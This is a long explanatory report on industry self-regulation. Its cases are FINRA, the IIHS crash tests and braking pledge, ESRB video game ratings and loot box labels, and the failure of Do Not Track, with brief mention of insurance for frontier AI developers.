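In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to a summary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court distinguished immediate expulsion from other penalties because it forces a firm to close its securities business, which a later win at the SEC cannot undo. FINRA changed its rules so that fast-track expulsions take effect only after SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader arguments in June 2025, and the case went back to the trial court.

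Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's challenge to FINRA's constitutionality on 23 April 2026, ruling for FINRA on seven of the eight claims. The eighth, that Alpine had a right to a jury, belonged in an appeals court, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports. Howell held that FINRA is a private organisation subordinate to the SEC, which can change any of its rules and review any of its penalties. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

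Howell's answer depends on the SEC's legal powers, but critics are more interested in how the SEC uses them. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who has represented brokers in other cases, told Financial Planning that the SEC reviews a record FINRA compiled, which makes the review "symbolic at best". Kennedy has an obvious interest in saying so, but Hammond made much the same complaint about agencies that defer to the bodies they oversee.

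The argument about juries may prove more dangerous to FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not use its in-house judges to seek penalties for fraud from a defendant who wanted a jury. Brokers now argue that the same rule should apply to FINRA. In a case brought by a broker, Eric Smith, most of a federal appeals panel thought that the SEC had probably violated the right to a jury, according to NCLA, which represents Smith, but the panel ruled that it could do nothing because he had not raised the point with the SEC first. *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge* (Bantz, 2026) reports that the appeals court refused in July to rehear a challenge of this kind. By October a penalised broker had asked the Supreme Court to decide whether brokers must go to the SEC first, according to *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026).

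### Abolish it, or give it back to the industry?

Some members of Congress want to pass a law moving FINRA's rulemaking, examinations and enforcement to the SEC. Representative Lisa McClain introduced a House bill to do this, the Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act, in April 2025, but it has made little progress. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's conservative programme for government, calls FINRA "ineffective, costly, opaque, and largely impervious to reform", according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*.

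Many brokers would welcome the change. Larry Shumbres, who runs a financial technology company, told the same outlet that the firms and advisers he hears from would all rather report to the SEC because it has fewer rules. Their preference for fewer rules is a weak reason to abolish FINRA if the aim is to protect customers. It is also mild evidence that the industry does not fully control FINRA, since fewer members would want to leave a regulator that did only what they wanted.

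Small firms complain more specifically that FINRA is bringing more formal actions against them. The law firm CSG Law counted 103 such actions in 2025, 27 per cent more than in 2024, although the total for all firms fell. According to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire*, FINRA disputes a claim that actions against small firms have risen by 90 per cent since 2020, but accepts that there has been a smaller increase. On their own, these counts are consistent with large firms using FINRA against weaker rivals, but also with small firms breaking more rules.

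The main argument for keeping FINRA is that it has the capacity to examine brokerage firms. Its members pay for its examiners, whereas the SEC depends on Congress for its budget and lost hundreds of employees in 2025. If the SEC took over FINRA's 3,200 firms without the money to examine them, customers would have less protection, whatever the SEC's formal powers. The argument would be weaker if Congress also transferred the members' fees to the SEC, which it could do. Nobody has shown that private examiners are better than public ones with the same budget.

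FINRA is reforming itself in ways its members like. In June FINRA (2026) published an outside review of its enforcement programme by Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner. Their 24 recommendations include a neutral decision-maker to hear firms' objections to demands for information, and limits on investigating some conduct more than five years old. The reviewers also want FINRA to consider alternatives to formal action and to put less weight on the number of cases it brings. The changes would address many of the firms' long-standing complaints, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*.

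Some of this is plainly fair, as Frank Black's ten years suggest. But Eckert and Paredes based their advice on dozens of meetings and their own judgement, and say they did no data analysis, testing or audit. They took no position on whether FINRA should enforce more or less. So the review cannot show whether the programme deters misconduct, or whether a time limit would let off brokers whose victims are slow to notice a loss.

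On 2 November FINRA went further and asked the SEC to let the industry control its board. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more from the industry than from the public. FINRA argues that the reason for a public majority no longer applies because NASD sold Nasdaq, and that professional staff, independent adjudicators and the SEC now protect its independence. The audit committee would keep its public majority, according to Bureaucracy Times.

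The sale ended the conflict that produced the odd-eighths affair, but a more basic one remains. Brokers can profit when customers know less than they do, and under the proposed change those same brokers would hold most of the votes on the rules. The SEC must approve the change and separately release FINRA from the undertaking on board membership that NASD accepted in 1996.

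## How did the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety change cars without any power over carmakers?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has none of FINRA's powers. It can't fine a carmaker or keep a car off the market, but carmakers changed the structure of 97 models in the four years after it introduced one new crash test.

### Why insurers pay for crash tests

More than 100 insurers fund the institute, and together they collect 94 per cent of American premiums for private car liability cover, according to IIHS's *Membership*. Each pays in proportion to its premiums. An insurer sets premiums before it knows how many claims it will receive, so it keeps more of the money if crashes become rarer or milder. Competition probably forces insurers to pass much of the saving on to drivers eventually, but in the meantime every insurer has a reason to want safer cars.

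Insurers could free-ride, because even those that paid nothing would benefit from safer cars. The institute reduces this problem by giving members things that outsiders can't get, including claims data that cover most of the American market. The scheme is also cheap, with insurers contributing a total of $600 million over the years, according to *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026).

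The institute is an outside rater funded by insurers, so it has no carmaker members to lose when it publishes a poor grade. But insurers' interests aren't identical to the public's. From 1992 to 2010, for example, the institute ran low-speed bumper tests to estimate repair bills, which matter a good deal to insurers but have little to do with deaths.

### From a harder test to a redesigned car

In the government's frontal crash test, a car hits a barrier as wide as itself at 35 mph, according to Work Truck. In the test the institute introduced in 1995, the car travels at 40 mph and only 40 per cent of its width hits the barrier, so a smaller part of its structure has to absorb the impact. A car that does well in the government's test can therefore do badly in the institute's.

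The institute's standard for roofs was also stricter than the law's. To earn a good grade, a roof had to withstand four times the vehicle's weight. A roof that only just met the 2009 federal standard would have earned a marginal grade, the second lowest of four.

The institute publishes its grades and gives awards that carmakers can advertise. This puts pressure on carmakers only if buyers care. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, examined whether buyers responded after the Volvo S60 did well in a new test and most of its rivals did not. At the 158 dealers that supplied figures, S60 sales rose 41 per cent, from 267 in the week before the announcement to 376 in the week after.

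That figure overstates the test's effect, because the week before the announcement was slow. Almost the same group of dealers had sold 317 S60s a week earlier, and sales in the week after the announcement were only 16 per cent higher than that. The S60's share of Volvo's sales is a better guide. It rose from between 30 and 33 per cent in the two weeks before the announcement to about 40 per cent in the following two weeks. The grade therefore seems to have influenced buyers, at least for two weeks and for a brand that already marketed itself on safety.

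### How carmakers learned to pass on one side only

The institute developed the test that helped Volvo because people were still dying in frontal crashes, even though nearly all new cars earned good grades in its existing frontal test by the late 2000s. In 2009 its researchers found that in nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or badly hurt people in the front seats of cars with good grades, only a small part of the car's front had struck the other vehicle or object. A crash like that can miss the main structure that carmakers had built to absorb the impact.

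In 2012 the institute began crashing cars at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that overlapped only a quarter of their width, on the driver's side. Claims Journal (2012) reported that of the first 11 models tested, all luxury or near-luxury, two earned good grades, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, and that the poor ones included a Mercedes and an Audi. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good grade.

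Then the institute's engineers crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had good grades on the driver's side, but only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough to earn one on the passenger's side, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the Toyota RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Some of the SUVs performed differently on the two sides even though both sides looked the same with the bumper covers off.

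The gap in protection between the driver's and passenger's sides of a RAV4 is unflattering to the carmakers, but it is also the best evidence that the institute changed their cars. The passenger's side shows roughly what the driver's side would have been like without the institute's test. The same company built both sides under the same federal rules and for the same buyers, and the main difference is that the institute tested only the driver's side. Part of the gap has innocent causes. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, and the institute had encouraged carmakers to fix that side first if that was quicker.

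A further check supports this reading. When the engineers ran the older, 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V, both cars did about as well as on the driver's side. IIHS notes that countries where people drive on the left already run that test on the right-hand side of the car, while only IIHS ran the newer test.

The institute began grading the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first batch was rated poor or marginal for structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). By 2023, nearly every vehicle the institute tested earned a good grade on both sides.

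A test that every car passes no longer helps buyers choose between cars, so the institute has to keep replacing its tests. It dropped the roof test in 2022 for this reason. By 2025 many carmakers were struggling with a new version of the original frontal test, which adds a dummy the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old in the back seat, according to The Autopian's *A New Crash Test Is Kicking Automakers’ Butts*.

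### Did better grades save lives?

The institute itself did most of the research on whether better crash-test grades meant fewer deaths, and the results differ a good deal from test to test.

For the original frontal test, Farmer (2005) compared the two drivers in each crash between vehicles of the same type, one graded good and the other poor. In head-on crashes, the driver of the better-graded vehicle had 74 per cent lower odds of dying, with a margin of error from 28 to 91 per cent. Schumacher and colleagues report that the reduction across all crashes between such pairs was 34 per cent, which was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

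The side test has stronger support. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund studied 357 drivers killed when their cars were hit on the left between 2000 and 2009. They included only models with standard side airbags, so that differences between grades would not simply reflect which cars had airbags. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, they found that drivers of cars with good grades were 70 per cent less likely to die in such a crash than drivers of cars with poor grades.

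Teoh and Lund also found that cars with better side grades mostly had lower death rates in other kinds of crash, which complicates their findings. They take this as a sign that a stronger car body helps in any collision, which is plausible. It could also mean that careful people buy cars with good grades, or that those cars had other safety equipment.

The measured benefit is much smaller for the 2012 test. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of cars rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The study had to count all frontal crashes because federal records don't show which ones were of the kind the test imitates, as IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains. If a quarter of the deaths came from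 crashes of that kind, and the redesigns helped in no others, a 12 per cent reduction overall would mean that the risk of death in those crashes fell by about half.

Schumacher and colleagues combined the tests into one estimate, that the institute's grades saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They asked how many more people would have died in each year if the share of cars with good grades had stayed where it was when each test began:

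lives saved = deaths × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

*E* is the proportion by which a good grade cuts the death rate, *G* is the share of cars with good grades that year, and *G₀* is the share at the start. Suppose 1,000 people died, a good grade cuts the death rate by 40 per cent, and the share of cars with good grades has risen from 20 to 70 per cent. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.72, or about 278 lives saved.

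The estimate credits the institute with the whole rise from 20 to 70 per cent, but carmakers might have strengthened their cars anyway because of federal standards, foreign tests or cheaper engineering. Schumacher and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing only cars with certain safety features, and they argue that the timing of the improvements fits the institute's tests better than the government's. If half of the rise would have happened anyway, the estimate falls by half, to about 24,000. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, did not try to estimate how many lives its own or the institute's crash tests saved after the late 1970s, because it had already counted the improvements under particular technologies and rules.

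The researchers also value the lives saved at $538 billion, nearly 900 times what insurers contributed. That ratio overstates the programme's rate of return because it leaves out what carmakers spent on redesigning and strengthening their cars, which could easily be much more than the cost of the crash tests. The programme may still be a bargain, since even a tenth of the estimated lives saved would be worth far more than $600 million.

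### The braking pledge

In 2016 the institute tried something closer to self-regulation. Together with NHTSA, it persuaded 20 carmakers to promise automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver is about to hit something. The carmakers agreed to fit it to at least 95 per cent of their cars and light trucks by the production year ending in August 2023. The deadline for heavier pickups and vans was the production year beginning in September 2025.

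Four carmakers had fitted automatic emergency braking to at least 95 per cent of their light vehicles by 2019, ten by 2020, 15 by 2022 and all 20 by 2023. The table shows the share at four companies that started at different levels, using figures from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

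| Carmaker | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ford | 65% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| General Motors | 29% | 47% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 10% | 14% | 96% | 96% |

The pledge probably made little difference to Volvo, which met its target years early. It more likely influenced General Motors, which was below half in 2020 and reached the target only in the final year. But customers were coming to expect the system, and competition could have produced the same late rush. All these figures came from the carmakers. Jaguar Land Rover appeared at zero in 2020 because it had not reported that its systems met the standard, although Consumer Reports, a product-testing group that helped to monitor the pledge, listed automatic braking as standard on all of its 2021 models.

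The institute forecast that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on research showing that these systems halve rear-end crashes. It gave the same figures in 2020 and 2023.

The standard was also low. A system could qualify by slowing a car from 25 mph to 15, and it did not have to detect pedestrians. In 2020 Consumer Reports criticised the companies that were slowest to adopt automatic braking and wanted NHTSA to require systems that worked at highway speeds and recognised pedestrians. In 2023 General Motors had fitted automatic braking to more than 95 per cent of its vehicles overall, but to only 6 per cent of its heavier ones.

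Congress ordered a binding rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. The rule requires cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade association called the rule disastrous and sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

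On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that its early tests of 2025 models showed that current systems struggle to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and notes that about 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of the technology. Both descriptions of the cars can be right, because a system can meet the pledge but fall far short of the rule.

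So the pledge got a modest technology into almost every new car before any law required it, but it didn't get carmakers to accept a demanding standard. It may have delayed the law, as Maxwell and colleagues' model of voluntary schemes would suggest, but it didn't prevent it.

### When do insurers reduce risk?

The influence of the institute's grades depends on buyers, who care most about the people inside their own car. Its side test strikes a car with a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup, because those vehicles kill more people in the cars they hit. The grade measures how well the struck car withstands the impact, but an SUV doesn't get a lower grade for the harm it would do to another car. Insurers do pay when their customers injure pedestrians, and the institute requires pedestrian detection for its awards, with a night-time test since 2023. But the 48,352 lives in its estimate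 are all of people inside vehicles.

Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an insurer reduces harm overall only if its efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect, and only if something was making people too careless to begin with.

One common cause is that a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. It could spend $2 million a year to halve that chance. This would save the public $5 million a year in expected damage but save the firm only $500,000, so the firm doesn't do it. If the law made the firm insure the full $1 billion, and its insurer priced the risk accurately, the precaution would cut its premium by $5 million, which is more than the precaution costs.

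That only works if the insurer can see whether customers take the precaution and is willing to charge them more if they don't. Trout cites cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to complete checklists instead of reducing risk. A strict insurer may lose customers to a more lenient rival.

The car insurers avoided much of this difficulty because their customers were drivers, not the carmakers whose cars they graded. A driver who buys a safer car has no reason to resent the institute. The insurers also shared the cost of research that no driver would have paid for alone. Trout regards such cooperation among insurers as the exception.

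The institute also had plenty of evidence, because the government records every fatal crash and more than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. The institute could see which kinds of crash were still killing people in cars with good ratings, design a test for those crashes, and check several years later whether fewer drivers died.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could do the most good by covering rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put little pressure on firms to prevent them and managers tend to underestimate them. He therefore proposes compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers. But he also says that insurers' success depends partly on how frequent and predictable losses are. An insurer of rare disasters, such as the mutual company owned by American nuclear operators, has far fewer accidents than a car insurer to show it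 which precautions work.

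## Where did video game ratings succeed, and where did they stop?

Unlike the highway institute, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) is part of the industry whose products it rates. Game publishers created it through their trade association after two senators threatened to have the federal government step in.

### The threat of a federal rating law

In December 1993 the Senate held a hearing on violent and sexually explicit games. Earlier that day more than 100 companies had promised to rate their games, hoping to avoid a mandatory federal system, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Senator Herbert Kohl was not satisfied. He told the industry's witnesses that "if you don't do something about it, we will", the Roanoke Times reported.

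Two months later, Kohl and Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, which would have set up a five-member federal commission to help the industry devise voluntary ratings. The commission would have closed early if it found the ratings adequate. After a year, it could have required companies to tell buyers about violence and sex in their games. The bill gave it no power to ban games or to stop shops from selling them to children.

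The industry presented its ratings in July 1994, and the senators said they would withdraw the bill if game makers policed themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994). Maxwell and colleagues' model describes this kind of bargain, though here the senators gave up little except a government check on whether the labels were good enough.

### How a game gets its rating

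The publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire and sends the ESRB a video that includes the game's most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend an age category and a description of the content, according to ESRB's *Ratings Process*. The publisher can accept the rating or change the game and resubmit it.

The raters have no ties to the industry, and the ESRB keeps their names secret. They don't play the games before release because some take more than 50 hours and unfold differently for each player, as the ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Testers play some games after release to check that the publisher left nothing out.

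Publishers pay to have their games rated. The fee was $500 a game in 1994, and GamesIndustry.biz later reported a discounted fee of $3,000 for some boxed games that cost less than $1 million to make. The ESRB can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding content.

For games sold only as downloads, the developer answers a questionnaire and software generates the rating at no charge. In 1994, computer game makers proposed a rival scheme that also relied on companies' own answers. The senators liked it less than the ESRB's scheme, according to Supermarket News.

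Every console maker requires games to have a rating, and so do most large shops. Toys R Us and Wal-Mart, then the two largest sellers of video games, promised when the ratings launched to stock only rated games. The console makers Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft belong to the trade association that runs the ESRB, according to Axios' *Game industry lobby flexes influence despite E3 cash crunch* (2022), so one of the two groups that enforce the rating requirement is part of the industry itself.

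### What the undercover shoppers found

Wal-Mart said in 1994 that asking every buyer for proof of age would probably be "cumbersome". From 2000, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, tested whether shops asked for proof of age. It sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops without a parent to try to buy music with an explicit-content label and games rated M (Mature), meant for people aged 17 and over.

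The table shows the share of children who managed to make a purchase. The figures come from the FTC (2009) and the agency's announcements of the 2010–11 and 2012 rounds.

| Round | M-rated games | Explicit-content CDs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 83% |
| 2005–06 | 42% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | 56% |
| 2009 | 20% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 47% |

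Cinemas came between the two. They sold tickets for R-rated films, which admit under-17s only with an adult, to 28 per cent of the children in 2009, 33 per cent in 2010–11 and 24 per cent in 2012.

Shops initially sold games and CDs to children at the same rate, so music offers a rough counterfactual. That rate fell by 72 percentage points for games and 38 for CDs, a difference of 34 points. But the music label does not name an age, so a shop that wanted to enforce it had no clear age limit to apply.

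Films on DVD make a fairer comparison, because the R and M ratings set the same age limit and the same shops sold both. In 2010–11 Target sold M-rated games to 8 per cent of the children who tried to buy them, and R-rated DVDs to 61 per cent. The gap was smaller at Best Buy (16 and 32 per cent) and Walmart (20 and 27 per cent). In 2012 Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy an M-rated game, but sold R-rated DVDs to about half of those who tried.

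Target used the same staff for both, so careful staff can't explain the difference. The FTC found a likelier explanation in 2009. Seven of eight major game retailers had programmed their registers to prompt cashiers to check photo ID whenever they scanned an M-rated game. Most of these retailers also belonged to an ESRB council that sent undercover shoppers twice a year. Kmart and Borders had policies against selling explicit CDs to children, but children could buy them there as easily as anywhere else.

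The fall for games is somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The 2005–06 round covered 406 shops, and the 100 that were local or regional sold to 63 per cent of the children, compared with 35 per cent at national chains. The 2010–11 figure of 13 per cent comes entirely from 278 visits to six national chains. For national chains alone, the fall was from 35 per cent to 13, which is still large.

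The ESRB doesn't deserve all the credit. The FTC published results for individual chains, which gave each a reason to avoid coming last, and several states were passing laws against selling such games to children. The surveys also measured only refused sales, and a child who was refused could still ask a parent to buy the game or play it at a friend's house. In 2009, the FTC checked six retailers' websites, and all of them let people buy M-rated games with a gift card, which a child could buy with cash. The surveys also couldn't show whether the games harmed children, or how much harm a refused sale prevented.

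The FTC praised publishers' compliance with the ESRB's advertising rules but considered some of them lenient. Publishers could advertise M-rated games on television programmes if under-17s made up less than 35 per cent of the audience, and in magazines if they made up less than 45 per cent of readers. Publishers could therefore follow the rules and still reach many teenagers.

### A hidden scene and an expensive penalty

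In 2005 players found a sexually explicit minigame on the discs of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which had an M rating. The developer, Rockstar Games, had made it inaccessible, but a modification called "Hot Coffee" unlocked it. The ESRB revoked the rating on 20 July, and Rockstar agreed to tell shops to stop selling the game until it had fixed the problem (ESRB, 2005). Shops could put an Adults Only sticker on their copies or exchange them for a version without the minigame.

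Many national chains pulled the game from their shelves, and its publisher, Take-Two, put the cost of returns at $24.5 million, according to the FTC. That is more than 24 times the largest fine the ESRB now lists. The cost was so high because certain major retailers would not stock Adults Only games.

The ESRB did worse at detection. Its raters had seen only what the company showed them, and outsiders found the rest. In response, the ESRB required publishers to disclose relevant content on a disc even if players can't reach it. A 2006 Senate bill would have gone further and required raters to have hands-on time with the full game, but it failed.

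The FTC then charged Take-Two and Rockstar with deceiving buyers about the content behind the rating. The companies settled without a fine, but each future violation could cost them up to $11,000. So although no agency supervises the ESRB, the FTC was willing to punish companies that misused the board's ratings.

### Did shops relax once the states could not act?

The outcry over Hot Coffee prompted a series of state laws banning the sale of some games to minors, according to GameSpot's *FTC Hot Coffee ruling scalds, but doesn't burn Take-Two*. California's law reached the Supreme Court as *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. In June 2011 the court struck it down, ruling that the constitution protects games as speech. Its opinion cited the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), the report with the 20 per cent figure, as evidence that the voluntary system already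 kept most such games from children. The threat of such laws may have helped to produce the industry's good record, and that record then helped to remove the threat.

Children bought M-rated games on 13 per cent of attempts both in the winter before the ruling and in the spring of 2012. If shops had been refusing children mainly because they feared state bans, that share should have risen after the ruling. The lack of a rise counts mildly against the prediction that self-regulation slackens when the threat of a law fades.

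This is only mild evidence because the second survey came within a year of the ruling, and samples of this size could miss a change of a few points. Courts had also blocked California's law before it took effect, so shops may have discounted the threat long before 2011. By then the shops had also paid for their till prompts, so continuing to use the prompts cost little.

The last round was in 2012. The ESRB still tells parents that shops turn away 87 per cent of children, a figure now more than 14 years old. That figure doesn't show whether shops have become less strict since, and it doesn't cover downloads, which involve no cashier.

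### Loot boxes and the missing label

A loot box is something a player pays for without knowing what it contains, such as a pack of random footballers for a team in *EA Sports FC*. Critics compare it to gambling. In April 2020 the ESRB and its European counterpart, Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), announced the label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" for games that sell loot boxes. The label did not affect the age rating, so a game could carry it and still be rated suitable for everyone.

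In *Beneath the label*, Xiao (2023) checked how reliably the label appeared. One test compared the 66 games that both bodies had rated and at least one had labelled. The bodies disagreed on 40, mostly because PEGI had labelled older games retroactively and the ESRB had not. For example, PEGI labelled every edition of EA's football series from *FIFA 15* to *FIFA 22*, while the ESRB labelled only the last two. Xiao then excluded the games where the disagreement had a reasonable explanation, which left 31. The bodies disagreed on five of these, or 16 per cent. Xiao blamed the ESRB for four of the five, though the ESRB admitted only one mistake. Buyers of newly released games could generally rely on the label.

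The other test covered popular games on Google's app store that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. Of the games that still sold loot boxes, 71 per cent had no label. An international coalition that includes the ESRB and PEGI runs the ratings there, and it required the label only for games submitted after February 2022, so many of the unlabelled games did not break the rule. This limit makes the label less useful to parents, since the most popular games tend to be older. Apple's store didn't let developers show the label.

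Legal rules on loot boxes also have a mixed record. Among top iPhone games with loot boxes, 64 per cent in Britain disclosed the odds, as Apple requires, compared with 95.6 per cent in mainland China, where the law requires it. But Belgium declared loot boxes illegal gambling in 2018 and did not enforce the law. In mid-2022, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold them, according to *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, so compliance was lower than with Apple's disclosure rule in Britain.

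### Does the ESRB go easier on revenue?

Refusing to sell M-rated games to children never cost the industry much money, because such games were 16 per cent of those sold in 2008, three-quarters of players were adults, and a child could return with a parent. A higher age rating for a football game that sells loot boxes could cost far more. VGC's *All games with loot boxes in them will be rated minimum PEGI* (2026) described EA as almost certain to keep loot boxes even if they led to a higher rating, because it earns so much from them. EA is also a member of the association that owns the ESRB.

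Xiao's results only partly support the suspicion that the ESRB protects this revenue. The ESRB labelled most new games correctly. It did worst in the app stores, which had too many games for it to keep up with long before loot boxes became an issue. In 2009 the FTC noted that the ESRB had not rated most mobile games. If revenue did influence the ESRB, the clearer sign is its choice of a rule that adds a label without changing the age rating.

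PEGI has abandoned that rule. Since June 2026 it has given new games with loot boxes a minimum rating of 16, and in October it began raising the ratings of digital games already on sale, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Games with loot boxes receive updated PEGI 16 rating*. Germany's rating body made a similar change in 2023. It reported that about 30 per cent of the games submitted since then met at least one of its new criteria, and that about a third of those got a higher age rating as a result.

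The ESRB has declined to follow. It told PC Gamer that its ratings depend on a game's content and context, and that its research shows parents want to be told about spending features but could be confused if those features changed the age category. This concern has some merit. A parent who sees a 16 on a football game may wonder whether it contains violence, and as recently as 2024 the head of PEGI's British administrator was reluctant to put such games in the same band as violent ones.

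The reply's weak point is that simulated gambling can already raise a game's rating, so a game where a character plays cards for pretend money may get a higher rating than one where a child spends real money on a random reward. The research is also the ESRB's own.

PEGI may have changed its position because European law was about to change. Sims reports in *ESRB won't adopt Europe's stricter loot box rating changes in the US* that PEGI admitted it wanted to head off regulators. In PocketGamer.biz's *This is a fundamental shift in the way that games are rated*, a member of PEGI's management board linked the reform to the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. Government representatives also take part in PEGI's decisions, so the reform was not purely an industry response to the threat of regulation.

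American bills on loot boxes have failed. New York is suing the games company Valve for illegal gambling, and Valve compares its random items to trading cards, according to Sims in *Europe's PEGI will raise age ratings for games with loot boxes*. That case puts less pressure on the ESRB than the 1994 bill did, because it concerns items players can resell, and players can't resell those in *EA Sports FC*. In October PEGI raised its age rating for *EA Sports FC* to 16, VGC reported in *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026). The ESRB had rated *EA Sports FC 26* E, for Everyone.

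## Why did Do Not Track fail?

Do Not Track had no gatekeeper like the console makers and shops that require game ratings. Each website decided for itself whether to obey a browser's request not to track its user.

### A request that users could not check

When someone opens a news article, the browser usually fetches the text from the newspaper and the ads from ad networks. A network may already have stored an identifying number in the browser, in a small file called a cookie. If its ads appear on thousands of sites, it can use that number to record what one person reads across them.

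When a user turned on Do Not Track, the browser sent the line "DNT: 1" with each of these requests. A zero meant the user accepted tracking, and no line meant the user had expressed no preference. The signal itself did not block anything, and W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the final specification, left other documents to define what a site had to do when it received the signal.

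Users who turned on Do Not Track could not see whether an ad network obeyed it. To deliver an ad, a network has to receive the browser's request and the user's internet address. The user's privacy depends on whether the network keeps that information afterwards on its own computers, which the user cannot inspect. Even if ads for shoes the user viewed last week stopped appearing, the network might have stopped using its record of the user without deleting it. The specification let a site reply with a code for "not tracking" and link to an outside audit, but the audit was optional and the code was only the site's own claim.

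A site that obeyed Do Not Track requests gave up advertising income, and its users couldn't tell it from a site that ignored the requests. Safety badges that nobody checks have the same problem.

### From the regulator's call to the advertisers' exit

In 2007 a group of consumer organisations proposed a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the list that lets Americans refuse telemarketing calls. Advertisers would have had to give the FTC the web addresses they tracked people from, so that users could block them. The idea made no progress until July 2010, when the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, departed from a prepared statement to a Senate committee and called for an industry-led scheme, according to Tene and Hughes's *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (2014). That December the FTC's staff wrote that the industry's existing efforts to regulate itself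 had "been too slow", as the law firm Foley & Lardner reported.

Mozilla added the Do Not Track signal to Firefox in early 2011, and all the major browsers had it by 2012, according to the University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020). In September 2011 a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, began meeting to decide what the signal should mean.

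In February 2012 the advertisers appeared to give in. The White House's *Plan to Protect Privacy in the Internet Age* announced that companies delivering nearly 90 per cent of behavioural advertisements, which are based on people's browsing, had committed to use Do Not Track. The companies included Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL. Next TV's *Industry Commits to Enforceable Browser-Based Do Not Track* reported that the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), the coalition that ran the industry's privacy code, hoped to have the system working in nine months.

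The next day Mike Zaneis, the chief lawyer of an advertising trade group, told the working group that the industry had not agreed to follow any W3C standard that differed from the DAA's code. That code let companies keep collecting data about people who opted out, for purposes such as market research and product development. Mayer (2012), a Stanford graduate student in the working group, emailed Zaneis to ask whether, with these exceptions, the code prohibited anything except personalised ads.

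On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Microsoft's *To Track or Not to Track* (2012) defended the decision with a survey in which 68 per cent of people were not comfortable with targeted advertising. The Digital Advertising Alliance (2012) objected the next day that Microsoft had acted alone and put the funding of free websites at risk. In October the Alliance said that its members could ignore a signal that a browser sent automatically, and that the bodies enforcing its code would not penalise them for doing so, according to Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*.

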